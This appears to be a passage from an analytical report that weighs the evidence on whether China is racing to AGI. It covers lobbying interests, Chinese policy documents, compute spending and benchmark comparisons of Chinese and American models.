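| Fox News | The government | The government |
| Wang, December 2023 | The government, $14.75 billion | The government, $5.5 billion requested |

The amounts in the last row give a ratio of 2.7, which explains "roughly three times". In July, Wang's footnote for the $14.75 billion cited CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. By December that footnote was gone, and the remaining one leads to a law firm's page about President Joe Biden's budget.

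CGTN was reporting a forecast by the market research firm IDC of all AI spending in China, by companies as well as the state. The claim therefore compares forecast total AI spending in China with what the US government alone requested. IDC also estimated that the world would spend $154 billion on AI in 2023, more than half of it in the United States. On a like-for-like comparison, the United States was spending about five times as much as China.

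Chinese government spending is much harder to establish. Allen (2023), an AI policy specialist at a Washington think tank, testified to the Commission that China doesn't publish the total for its national and local governments. In a 2019 report he had put it in the tens of billions of dollars. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University, estimated that the government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were more confident that the amount wasn't in the tens of billions. The two estimates partly measure different things, since Allen was counting all spending on China's AI plans. On his broader definition, China may well have outspent the American government, but Wang's figure measures something else and can't be used to confirm this.

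Wang told the subcommittee that AI was "China's Apollo project", and he used the phrase as a heading in December. He supported it with a sentence from a March 2023 article in the magazine *The Diplomat* that compared China's state-sponsored AI research to the Apollo programme.

Scale stood to gain from the alarm. It had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. In the December statement, Wang asked Congress for $500 million to prepare government data for AI and $100 million to test AI systems, both services that Scale sold. He may also have had a sincere motive, as he said that a 2019 visit to China, where he saw the state using computer vision to suppress its people, had persuaded him to help the US military.

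The same statement contains a judgment that has held up. Wang wrote that the United States was ahead in large language models but that China was "a fast follower" and was investing heavily to catch up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, whose quality surprised much of Washington. An analyst who had rejected the whole statement because of the bad number or the sales motive would have missed a good forecast.

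The House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2023), the official record of the July hearing, includes essays by Wang and by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Their inclusion makes it easier for later writers to cite Congress for the threat from China, but nobody has to check an essay's facts before it enters the record.

### Who promoted the race, and for what

*When the Chips are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the wider narrative. Liu's Transformer article draws on it. The paper dates American fear of losing an AI race to the State Council's 2017 plan. Soon afterward, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* comparing the contest to the space race.

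Companies then used the fear for several purposes, including resisting regulation. In 2018, when senators questioned him after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Zuckerberg said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has described similar appeals to the race in disputes over antitrust and data privacy.

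Military suppliers Palantir and Scale used the narrative to press the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and its AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

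Other advocates wanted to contain China. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Some of its staff and allied researchers later helped the Biden administration design the October 2022 chip controls. Liu writes that after ChatGPT appeared, several officials also came to believe that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would dominate. Under Trump, David Sacks and others kept the language of a race but used it to support the market-share argument for selling American technology abroad.

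Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors mostly compare what people said about China with what those people wanted. This works well for establishing who said what and when, but less well for establishing motive. After writing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. That gives him a financial interest in the race, but someone who believed the essay would also invest this way. The method is even weaker for establishing causes. The Pentagon might have doubled its AI budget request anyway, since AI was improving quickly and the war in Ukraine was showing what drones could do. Because the history relies on selected examples, it also leaves unclear how many people with nothing to gain were saying the same thing.

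Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where she is a resident journalist. Open Philanthropy wants to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from AI, which gives it a reason to prefer cooperation to a race. But it also funded RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two institutions that she credits with shaping Biden's policy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Because its grants went to both sides, it would be hard to predict Liu's conclusions from them alone.

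The narrative may also be helping to create the race. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. If enough Chinese officials conclude that the United States is racing to dominate them, Altman's claim that China is racing could become true, even if it was false when he made it.

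### The sceptics' interests

The sceptical sources also overlap. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). Amadori and colleagues quote an earlier paper of his, which says that the race narrative began as "a fiction" and that the real race is between mainly American companies. Rendall and colleagues cite *When the Chips are Down*, which he co-wrote, and one of his co-authors edits Transformer. For the history of the narrative, these sources largely come from one group, so they are not five independent sources. Other sceptics have done their own work on Chinese policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, for instance, has spent years studying how the Communist Party thinks about AI, so his reading of Chinese documents counts as a separate source.

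Financial interests can also encourage scepticism. The chip designer Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China, and the case for banning those sales is weaker if nobody is about to build a decisive AGI. However, its engineers may also understand better than most officials how quickly Chinese companies can replace American chips. Phenomenal World (2025) describes American technology companies as having reached the limits of what they can earn under the controls and looking for customers abroad. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and former partner at Andreessen's firm, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" and "effectively proven wrong". That view suits companies that want to sell abroad and investors who dislike safety rules.

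Other sceptics have sponsors with no obvious reason to like their conclusions. Späth (2026) wrote *The Great AI Game* under a cooperation with a defence ministry, yet he calls the contest "the race that isn't one". He still describes a struggle for global hegemony, so he doubts the word "race" more than the rivalry.

Beijing may have the strongest interest of all in what Americans believe about the race. If China were secretly trying to reach AGI first, its government would want Americans to believe that it was only putting AI into factories and hospitals, and to relax the chip controls. Its officials would say much the same thing if China weren't racing, so their reassurances deserve about as little weight as alarming statements from American military suppliers.

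Doug Kelly runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group that campaigns against AI regulation. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, Kelly said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Kelly's interest in opposing regulation doesn't show that the campaign is imaginary, but even if it is real, the argument for cooperation may still be sound.

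Chinese companies have the opposite incentive from their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. They may be sincere, but saying so also helps attract investors and researchers. The state's use of its money and computers is harder to fake than any of these statements, and Liu reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute.

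## Is China pursuing AGI?

Premise 1 of the race argument treats China as a single actor with a single aim. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian recommends deciding what "AGI" means and who "China" refers to before asking whether China takes AGI seriously. One of Qian's examples is the AGI Bar, a new bar in Shanghai where people make fun of the hype.

At least four groups could be pursuing AGI: the central leadership (the Communist Party's Politburo and the State Council, China's cabinet), local governments and state research institutes, companies, and the military. Each could do so by talking about AGI, funding research on it, or organising a national race to be first. American politicians who say that China is racing usually seem to mean that Beijing has organised a race, but evidence of talk and research grants is much easier to find than evidence of an organised race.

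### The Chinese term

Much of the evidence depends on how one translates 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general", in the sense of either "universal" or "suitable for many uses". A translator can write "artificial general intelligence", which English readers associate with machines that match humans, or "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot.

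William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the Chinese term clearly means AGI. They told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Their team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI, and they say writers use the two terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

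This is good evidence about scientists, but party officials may use the term more loosely. After the Politburo first used it in 2023, an article in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained it as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 essay written as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about China's intentions, treats that article as the official clarification. Another state newspaper, *Economic Daily*, defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition describes something more ambitious than a chatbot, but it doesn't use human ability as a benchmark.

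The best guide to the meaning of 通用 ("general") is often the term a writer contrasts it with. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models" together, where "general" clearly means usable in any industry. But when a Beijing institute announces that it is building agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, it makes sense to translate its aim as AGI. Because the word can have either meaning, how often it appears in Chinese documents is very weak evidence that China is pursuing AGI.

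### What the central leadership has promised

The State Council issued its AI development plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls it a seminal document. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *China AI Strategy*, the plan's principles include using the socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects, but also letting the market lead while the government plans and regulates. Advocates of racing and sceptics could therefore both quote the plan in support of their views.

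The strongest published argument that the plan was about AGI is Johnson's (2025) *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Johnson points to the plan's mention of "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The phrase does contain 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, but Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of naming AGI. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* finds that this plan and the documents after it rarely mention general systems. One mathematical topic in a long national plan is poor evidence of a national goal. The funding was also modest. ChinaTalk's Skeptic puts the budget of the resulting AI "megaproject" at $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects.

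In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, build an innovation ecosystem and guard against risks. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) translated the term as "artificial general intelligence", while Heide chose "general artificial intelligence". Heide still saw a real change in policy, because the Politburo had never promoted general systems before and the city of Beijing published detailed measures within weeks.

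Xi Jinping spoke about AI again in April 2025, at a Politburo study session he led. Johnson emphasises his call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". But the official headline, as translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), was that China should be "strongly oriented toward applications". Helen Toner, a CSET director, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that the official summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. AEI, a conservative American think tank with no obvious motive to play down China's ambitions, also concluded that Chinese policymakers care far more about adoption than about AGI. Xi seldom speaks about AI, so there is little evidence either way of what he personally believes.

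Four months later the State Council published its guidelines for the AI+ Initiative, a plan to put AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* reports that the plan aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. She doubts that anyone will hold officials to these exact numbers, and sees them mainly as Beijing's way of showing party cadres and companies where to put their effort.

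In March 2026, China released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy until 2030. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new plan. One sentence encourages innovation in several technologies, such as AI agents and robots, and ends by promising to explore development paths for 通用人工智能. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo used it in 2023.

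The verb "explore" is more informative than the disputed noun. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, thinks the verb shows that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up today's models is the only way to more general AI, and perhaps doesn't want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Premier Li Qiang's annual work report, delivered the same month, did not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, infers that the leadership sees AGI as a long-term aim, important enough for a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

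A government can still take a long-term aim seriously. These documents show that the central leadership has accepted general AI as worth researching. None gives a date for AGI, names a body responsible for building it or mentions reaching it first.

### The best case for pursuit

Johnson's main point holds even though the 2017 quotation is weak evidence. He argues that the Party wants both AGI and applications, so it is a mistake to treat them as alternatives in Chinese policy. Applications bring growth and popularity, and advances in the most capable models give China technology that foreigners cannot withhold. Finding many documents about factories doesn't refute this argument, because Johnson would expect to see them too.

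His best evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), directed by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In May 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power for developers of large models, release training data and explore "new paths toward AGI", including robots and systems that imitate the brain. Heide reports that city officials called the need for compute "urgent". Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai offered research challenges in five subfields that Johnson translates as parts of an AGI agenda.

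*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the most ambitious local project. Since 2021, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan have been building a platform for what they call "autonomously controllable AGI". A second group, led by Peking University with Zhu as its chief scientist, arrived in 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator". One of BIGAI's laboratory heads has described this as a virtual society containing millions of people, in which many AI agents interact and officials can test the effects of their decisions. The developers believe that AI will learn more like a person does if it acts in a real or simulated environment, an approach researchers call embodiment. The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main research funder, included work on such simulations in its January 2025 guide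 to AGI research grants, so some of the support comes from the central government.

If Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from embodiment, sceptics have less reason to treat China's lack of data centres on the scale of the largest American clusters as evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, examine Chinese doubts that language models lead to general AI. A government that shared those doubts could want AGI very much and still decline to spend $100 billion on chips. In a separate article, researchers at CSET argue that China is funding several routes to AGI at once, including large models, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces and robots.

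The case is weaker for the central leadership than for these projects. Johnson reads the industry ministry's phrase "general large models" as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but the contrast with industry-specific models suggests that "general" simply means general-purpose. He also says that the AI+ guidelines made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, though the passages he quotes are about agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises". If AI Safety in China is right that the term AGI was missing from major national documents between 2023 and 2026, the guidelines didn't mention it. He also takes a remark about superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the Party-state believes.

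Hannas and colleagues rely heavily on the Wuhan developers' own announcements. A researcher who wants money from a city government has a reason to call a project AGI, just as Scale AI had a reason to tell Congress about China's Apollo project. The developers also advertise the simulator as a tool for running large cities and monitoring population flows, which officials might buy without any interest in AGI.

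The hardware is also modest. Wuhan's AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If this refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals roughly 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were introduced in 2022. Wuhan's projected total for 2025, which Hannas and colleagues describe as the highest of any Chinese city, would equal about 30,000 H100s, spread over several centres. American companies were already putting 100,000 chips in a single cluster. Embodiment may need less compute than language models do, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to AGI with any amount of compute.

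### The companies

The heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI. DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says, "Our destination is AGI." Zhipu AI founder Tang Jie wants to "plan for AGI based on large models" and "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on in the next ten years. In January 2026, Tang and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent met in Beijing at the AGI-Next Frontier Summit. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* describes the summit's purpose as exploring new approaches and challenges in AGI development.

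Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has stated the most ambitious goals. In early 2025 he said that AGI was the company's "ultimate goal" and defined it as AI that can do more than 80% of what humans can do. He reasoned that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up about half of the world's GDP. By September 2025 he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. His reasons are commercial and would apply equally to an American company.

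Not every company agrees. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, has pulled back from building its own large models.

The Chinese companies that do want AGI have much less money than their American rivals. In early 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, and it has since said it will spend more. In 2024 alone, Amazon spent $77.8 billion on capital investment, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. Early in 2026 those three and Meta announced AI spending of $650 billion for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. That averages more than nine times Alibaba's original yearly figure for each company, and the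 four have since raised their plans.

The start-ups were further behind in funding. By spring 2025 Zhipu had received $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, and Moonshot $1 billion from Alibaba, while Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek had no outside investors because its parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, paid for everything. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that Chinese venture capitalists wanted quick profits. Chinese investors have since become keener. Zhipu sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and state-led funds had already invested in it in March 2025. The state has therefore funded a company that openly wants AGI, though the sums were of the same order as earlier investments in Zhipu.

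Spending understates ambition if a company can do more with each chip, and Chinese companies have become very good at this. Kyle Chan, who wrote the Brookings article, credits their methods, but adds that some of their success, though not all of it, may come from distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. To the extent that they rely on distillation, Chinese companies would find it harder to keep up their pace if American companies slowed down.

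### What the state does with its money

Chan himself thinks China is running different races, for efficiency, for adoption and for AI in physical products such as cars and robots. He says American companies treat AGI as a turning point in history, while most Chinese developers, with the exceptions of Liang and Wu, seldom discuss it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke make the stronger claim in The Wire China that China isn't racing to AGI. They write that most influential advisers in Beijing see current AI as a promising step towards AGI that probably won't get there by itself. They find no sign of a Manhattan-type project.

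Beijing's spending mostly fits this account. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, with Zhipu's chief executive and officials from several ministries at the launch. ChinaTalk's Believer considers this the clearest commitment so far. The support comes to $28 billion a year in loans, bonds, insurance and equity, and also covers robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-altitude aircraft. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, planned to spend $100 billion a year on compute alone. After the 2023 Politburo meeting, the industry ministry did fund projects labelled 通用人工智能, but it listed them alongside the metaverse, and they were to set up data centres with just 1,024 chips each by 2025.

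According to an estimate cited by ChinaTalk, companies and governments in China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. That would be enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the owners spread them among many smaller centres and left many underused. In the Five-Year Plan, Beijing responds with a national computing network. Schaefer, who also wrote for the DigiChina forum, explains that the network would pool computing power across the country and send work to centres with spare capacity. It is also meant to make compute cheaper for small and medium-sized firms. A government that wanted one laboratory to reach AGI first would give that laboratory the chips instead. But the plan also promises to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters, and if the state builds one and reserves it for a single laboratory, that could be a sign that it wants that laboratory to reach AGI first.

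Chinese companies may lack enormous clusters because of American chip controls rather than a lack of interest in AGI, and Chan names the controls as one reason for the Chinese approach. But when Washington relaxed its controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted imports to help Chinese chipmakers, choosing long-term independence over more compute now. If the leadership had believed that AGI was a few years away and would be decisive, it would have had good reason to buy as many H200s as it could. The import restrictions are probably the best single piece of evidence against a sprint to AGI, though they are compatible with a slower plan to reach it on Chinese chips.

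Beijing has also been willing to delay its own companies. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 and then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public. Vice premier Ding Xuexiang, who has a leading role in science policy, has said that China won't engage in "unrestrained international competition", though this may be diplomacy.

The evidence on secrecy is mixed. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. This shows that Beijing considers these people valuable, but it would protect them the same way if it saw AI as merely an important industry. Chinese companies also still publish technical reports and release their best models. Chen and Gu (2026) boast in the Chinese state newspaper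 article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* that anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A government running a secret race to AGI would probably not let its companies give away so much.

### Could Beijing be hiding a race?

China has hidden a major project before. Some of its best physicists disappeared from public life for years while it developed the nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite that it completed between 1964 and 1970. Xi likes to cite that effort, known in China as "two bombs, one satellite", as a model for technology policy in general. Evidence about China's military is especially poor. Hannas and colleagues report that Wuhan's supercomputing centre serves national defence among other fields, but military use of a supercomputer is not evidence of military research on AGI.

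The lack of evidence for a secret race is stronger evidence against one if a race would be hard to hide. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that Beijing is secretly racing, and thinks a real race would leave visible traces 80% of the time. If no traces appear, the chance falls to about 8%. If a race would leave traces only half the time, it falls to about 18%. These numbers are made up, but in both cases a secret race remains possible, though unlikely.

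China would probably struggle to hide a large national push for AGI. Beijing steers provinces, banks and companies through published plans, and it can't mobilise them around a goal it keeps secret. The project would also need so much electricity and so many chips that suppliers would notice. A small project in one company or military institute would be much easier to conceal, but its limited compute would be a handicap unless its scientists had found a way to build AGI that needed far less of it.

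A sudden halt in public work can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The equivalent today would be a group of well-known Chinese researchers leaving their companies and no longer publishing, or a leading company suddenly ending its model releases without a commercial reason.

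### Will China race later?

Many advocates would concede most of this but argue that China's leaders don't yet understand what AGI means. In their view, once those leaders do, they will use the whole power of the state to pursue it, so the United States should build its lead before then. Chinese policy can change quickly. Trivium China points out that AI agents became popular only a few months before they appeared in the Five-Year Plan.

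Unlike the simpler claim, this version has the weakness that almost nothing could refute it, since a race could always start next year. But it does imply that alarming events in AI should push Beijing towards AGI, and there have been several. After ChatGPT, the Politburo added one sentence to its policy and the industry ministry paid for small data centres. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Liang met both Li Qiang and Xi, and the government work report that followed promised AI phones, AI computers and the extensive application of large models. Each shock made Beijing care more about AI and spread it faster through the economy. A larger shock might have a different effect, for instance if an American company announced AGI and other governments believed it.

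Another version of the claim is that China will race because the United States does. Chinese officials who read that Washington wants global dominance may fund AGI for fear of coming second, and American officials would then cite that funding as proof that they had been right about China all along. Graylin warns in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding could lead to outcomes far worse than the threat it is meant to counter.

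There is some evidence that this is already happening with chips. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society finds the new Five-Year Plan more concerned with security than the previous one, which predates the main American chip controls. The new plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China less dependent on foreign technology. An article published at the same time in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, defended such measures by pointing to the American CHIPS Act, an American project it calls Project Genesis, and the European Chips Act. But China set up large funds for its chip industry in 2014 and, long before the controls, wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so American policy has at most strengthened an existing ambition. The same reaction isn't yet visible for AGI.

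The self-fulfilling version also makes the race argument harder to test. The argument requires that China would be likely to race even if the United States held back. Suppose the chance of this is 20%, but rises to 60% if the United States races, and that a China that would race against a restrained United States would also race against a racing one. If both countries then race, advocates will feel vindicated, but there is a two-in-three chance that the American race caused the Chinese one. Advocates can fairly answer that the United States is already racing and can't go back to see what China would have done. If China responds by racing too, premise 1 becomes true whoever is to blame, and American policy will have to deal with that.

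### The 2026 dialogue

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 their negotiators discussed AI during economic and trade talks, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Xi visited Washington a few days later. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

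The US and China described the agreement in different words. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his new name for artificial intelligence, "SUPER INTELLIGENCE". The Chinese foreign ministry answered that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept calling the technology artificial intelligence, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Americans spoke of a first meeting in November, while the Chinese spoke of the next round of talks.

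Trump seems to be using "super intelligence" as a better name for all AI, so Xi's politeness about it doesn't mean that he expects machines far more capable than humans. China's preference for the older term could mean that its government doesn't organise policy around superintelligence, or that it would rather not discuss its plans. The agenda is more informative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. If Chinese officials discuss uncontrollable agents in earnest, they take at least one danger of advanced AI seriously. But neither side announced anything that would limit the building of AGI or let one country inspect the other's data centres.

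Chinese policy has kept the same direction since the summit. On 21 October the Party and the State Council published guidelines on turning research into industry. National Law Review's *China Issues "Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation* notes that they list AI among frontier technologies, alongside quantum technology, robots, brain-computer interfaces and 6G, and call for varied technical routes. They also promise again to carry out the AI+ Initiative across industry. At an event in early December, the industry ministry said it would support advanced chips, basic algorithms, brain-inspired AI and world models, which learn to predict changes in their surroundings. 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, adds that more than 30% of China's large industrial companies now use AI. The interest in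 brain-inspired AI and world models supports CSET's claim that Beijing is backing several routes to more general AI. It gives much less support to the claim of a national sprint, which would require the government to choose between routes.

### The rating

| | Talks about AGI | Funds research on it | Organises a national race to be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central leadership | Holds with caveats: the term is rare and ambiguous | Holds with caveats: modest grants, several routes | Unsupported |
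| Local governments and state institutes | Solid | Solid | Unsupported |
| Companies | Solid for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot | Solid, with far less money than American rivals | Unsupported: they compete with each other as well as with Americans |
| Military | No rating | No rating | No rating |

The military gets no rating because there is too little public evidence to support one in either direction.

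The race argument's premise that China is pursuing AGI **holds with caveats**. Important Chinese companies and institutes want AGI and are working on it, and the central government gives some of them money and encouragement. The claim American politicians make more often, that China is racing to reach AGI before the United States, is **unsupported**. The prediction that China will start to race is also unsupported for now, as is the prediction that it never will.

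The difference affects what the United States can expect if it slows down. Liang and Wu would keep going if American companies paused, so an advocate of racing is right that a pause wouldn't stop Chinese work on AGI. But they would continue with the money and chips they have, without a state programme behind them unless Beijing changed its mind.

Several events would raise the rating:

- Beijing gives one laboratory, or a few, first claim on the country's best chips. A shared network that lowers costs for small firms doesn't count.
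- An official document sets a date for AGI and makes a named body responsible for it. The next annual work report, due in March 2027, is an obvious place to look.
- Beijing drops its limits on imported American chips and sends the chips to companies that say they want AGI.
- The government orders companies to stop publishing their best models, or well-known researchers leave them and stop publishing. A company that closes its models to make money, as Alibaba might, would be much weaker evidence.

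The rating should fall if the ministries follow the promise to "explore" general AI with only small grants, or if the phrase disappears from later plans. It should also fall if investors lose interest and the companies that now promise AGI scale back their promises, as 01.AI already has.

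## Do chip controls preserve an American lead?

Chinese companies that want AGI would keep working towards it during an American pause, so the race argument needs a reason to expect them to stay behind. Premise 2 is that the United States can preserve its lead by withholding chips. This assumes that the United States has a lead, that the lead depends on compute, and that the controls keep compute away from China. If American companies were ahead only because they had better researchers, for example, the controls could work perfectly without preserving the lead.

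### How long the lead is

Analysts measure a lead in months by finding the most recent American model that a new Chinese model equals or beats and counting the months between the two releases, though it is hard to decide what counts as equal.

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs its own tests, some of them private. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concentrates on dangerous abilities such as hacking. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* summarises Bloomberg Intelligence research that follows one public benchmark, LiveBench.

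| Source | What it compares | Period | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best model from each country | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight model and the best closed one | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on nine benchmarks | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and American models | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
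| UK AISI | Two Chinese models and American ones on cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Top LiveBench scores | October 2026 | 3% of the score, down from 15% earlier in the year |

Epoch AI compares open and closed models, not countries, but the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. If anything, the comparison overstates the Chinese lag, since Chinese companies keep some of their strongest models closed. An earlier Epoch estimate put the same lag at three months.

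A single index can put Chinese models' lag behind American ones at four months or nearly seven, depending on how the lag is calculated. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months. The estimates probably differ because the top score rises in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese model can be far below the newest American model and level with one from four months earlier.

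The choice of tests matters more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, close to the best American model. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public tests also overstate some companies' models more than others. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article on how Chinese laboratories keep up, reports that companies commonly buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, and concludes that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than American models with similar scores.

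CAISI combines its results by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities (θ) and task difficulties (δ) that best fit the results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

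CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so it has some interest in finding that China is behind but dangerous. However, it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's model on its own servers. Some of its findings are also not reassuring to Americans. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model, made by Zhipu (now called Z.ai), was as good at hacking as an American model only four months older.

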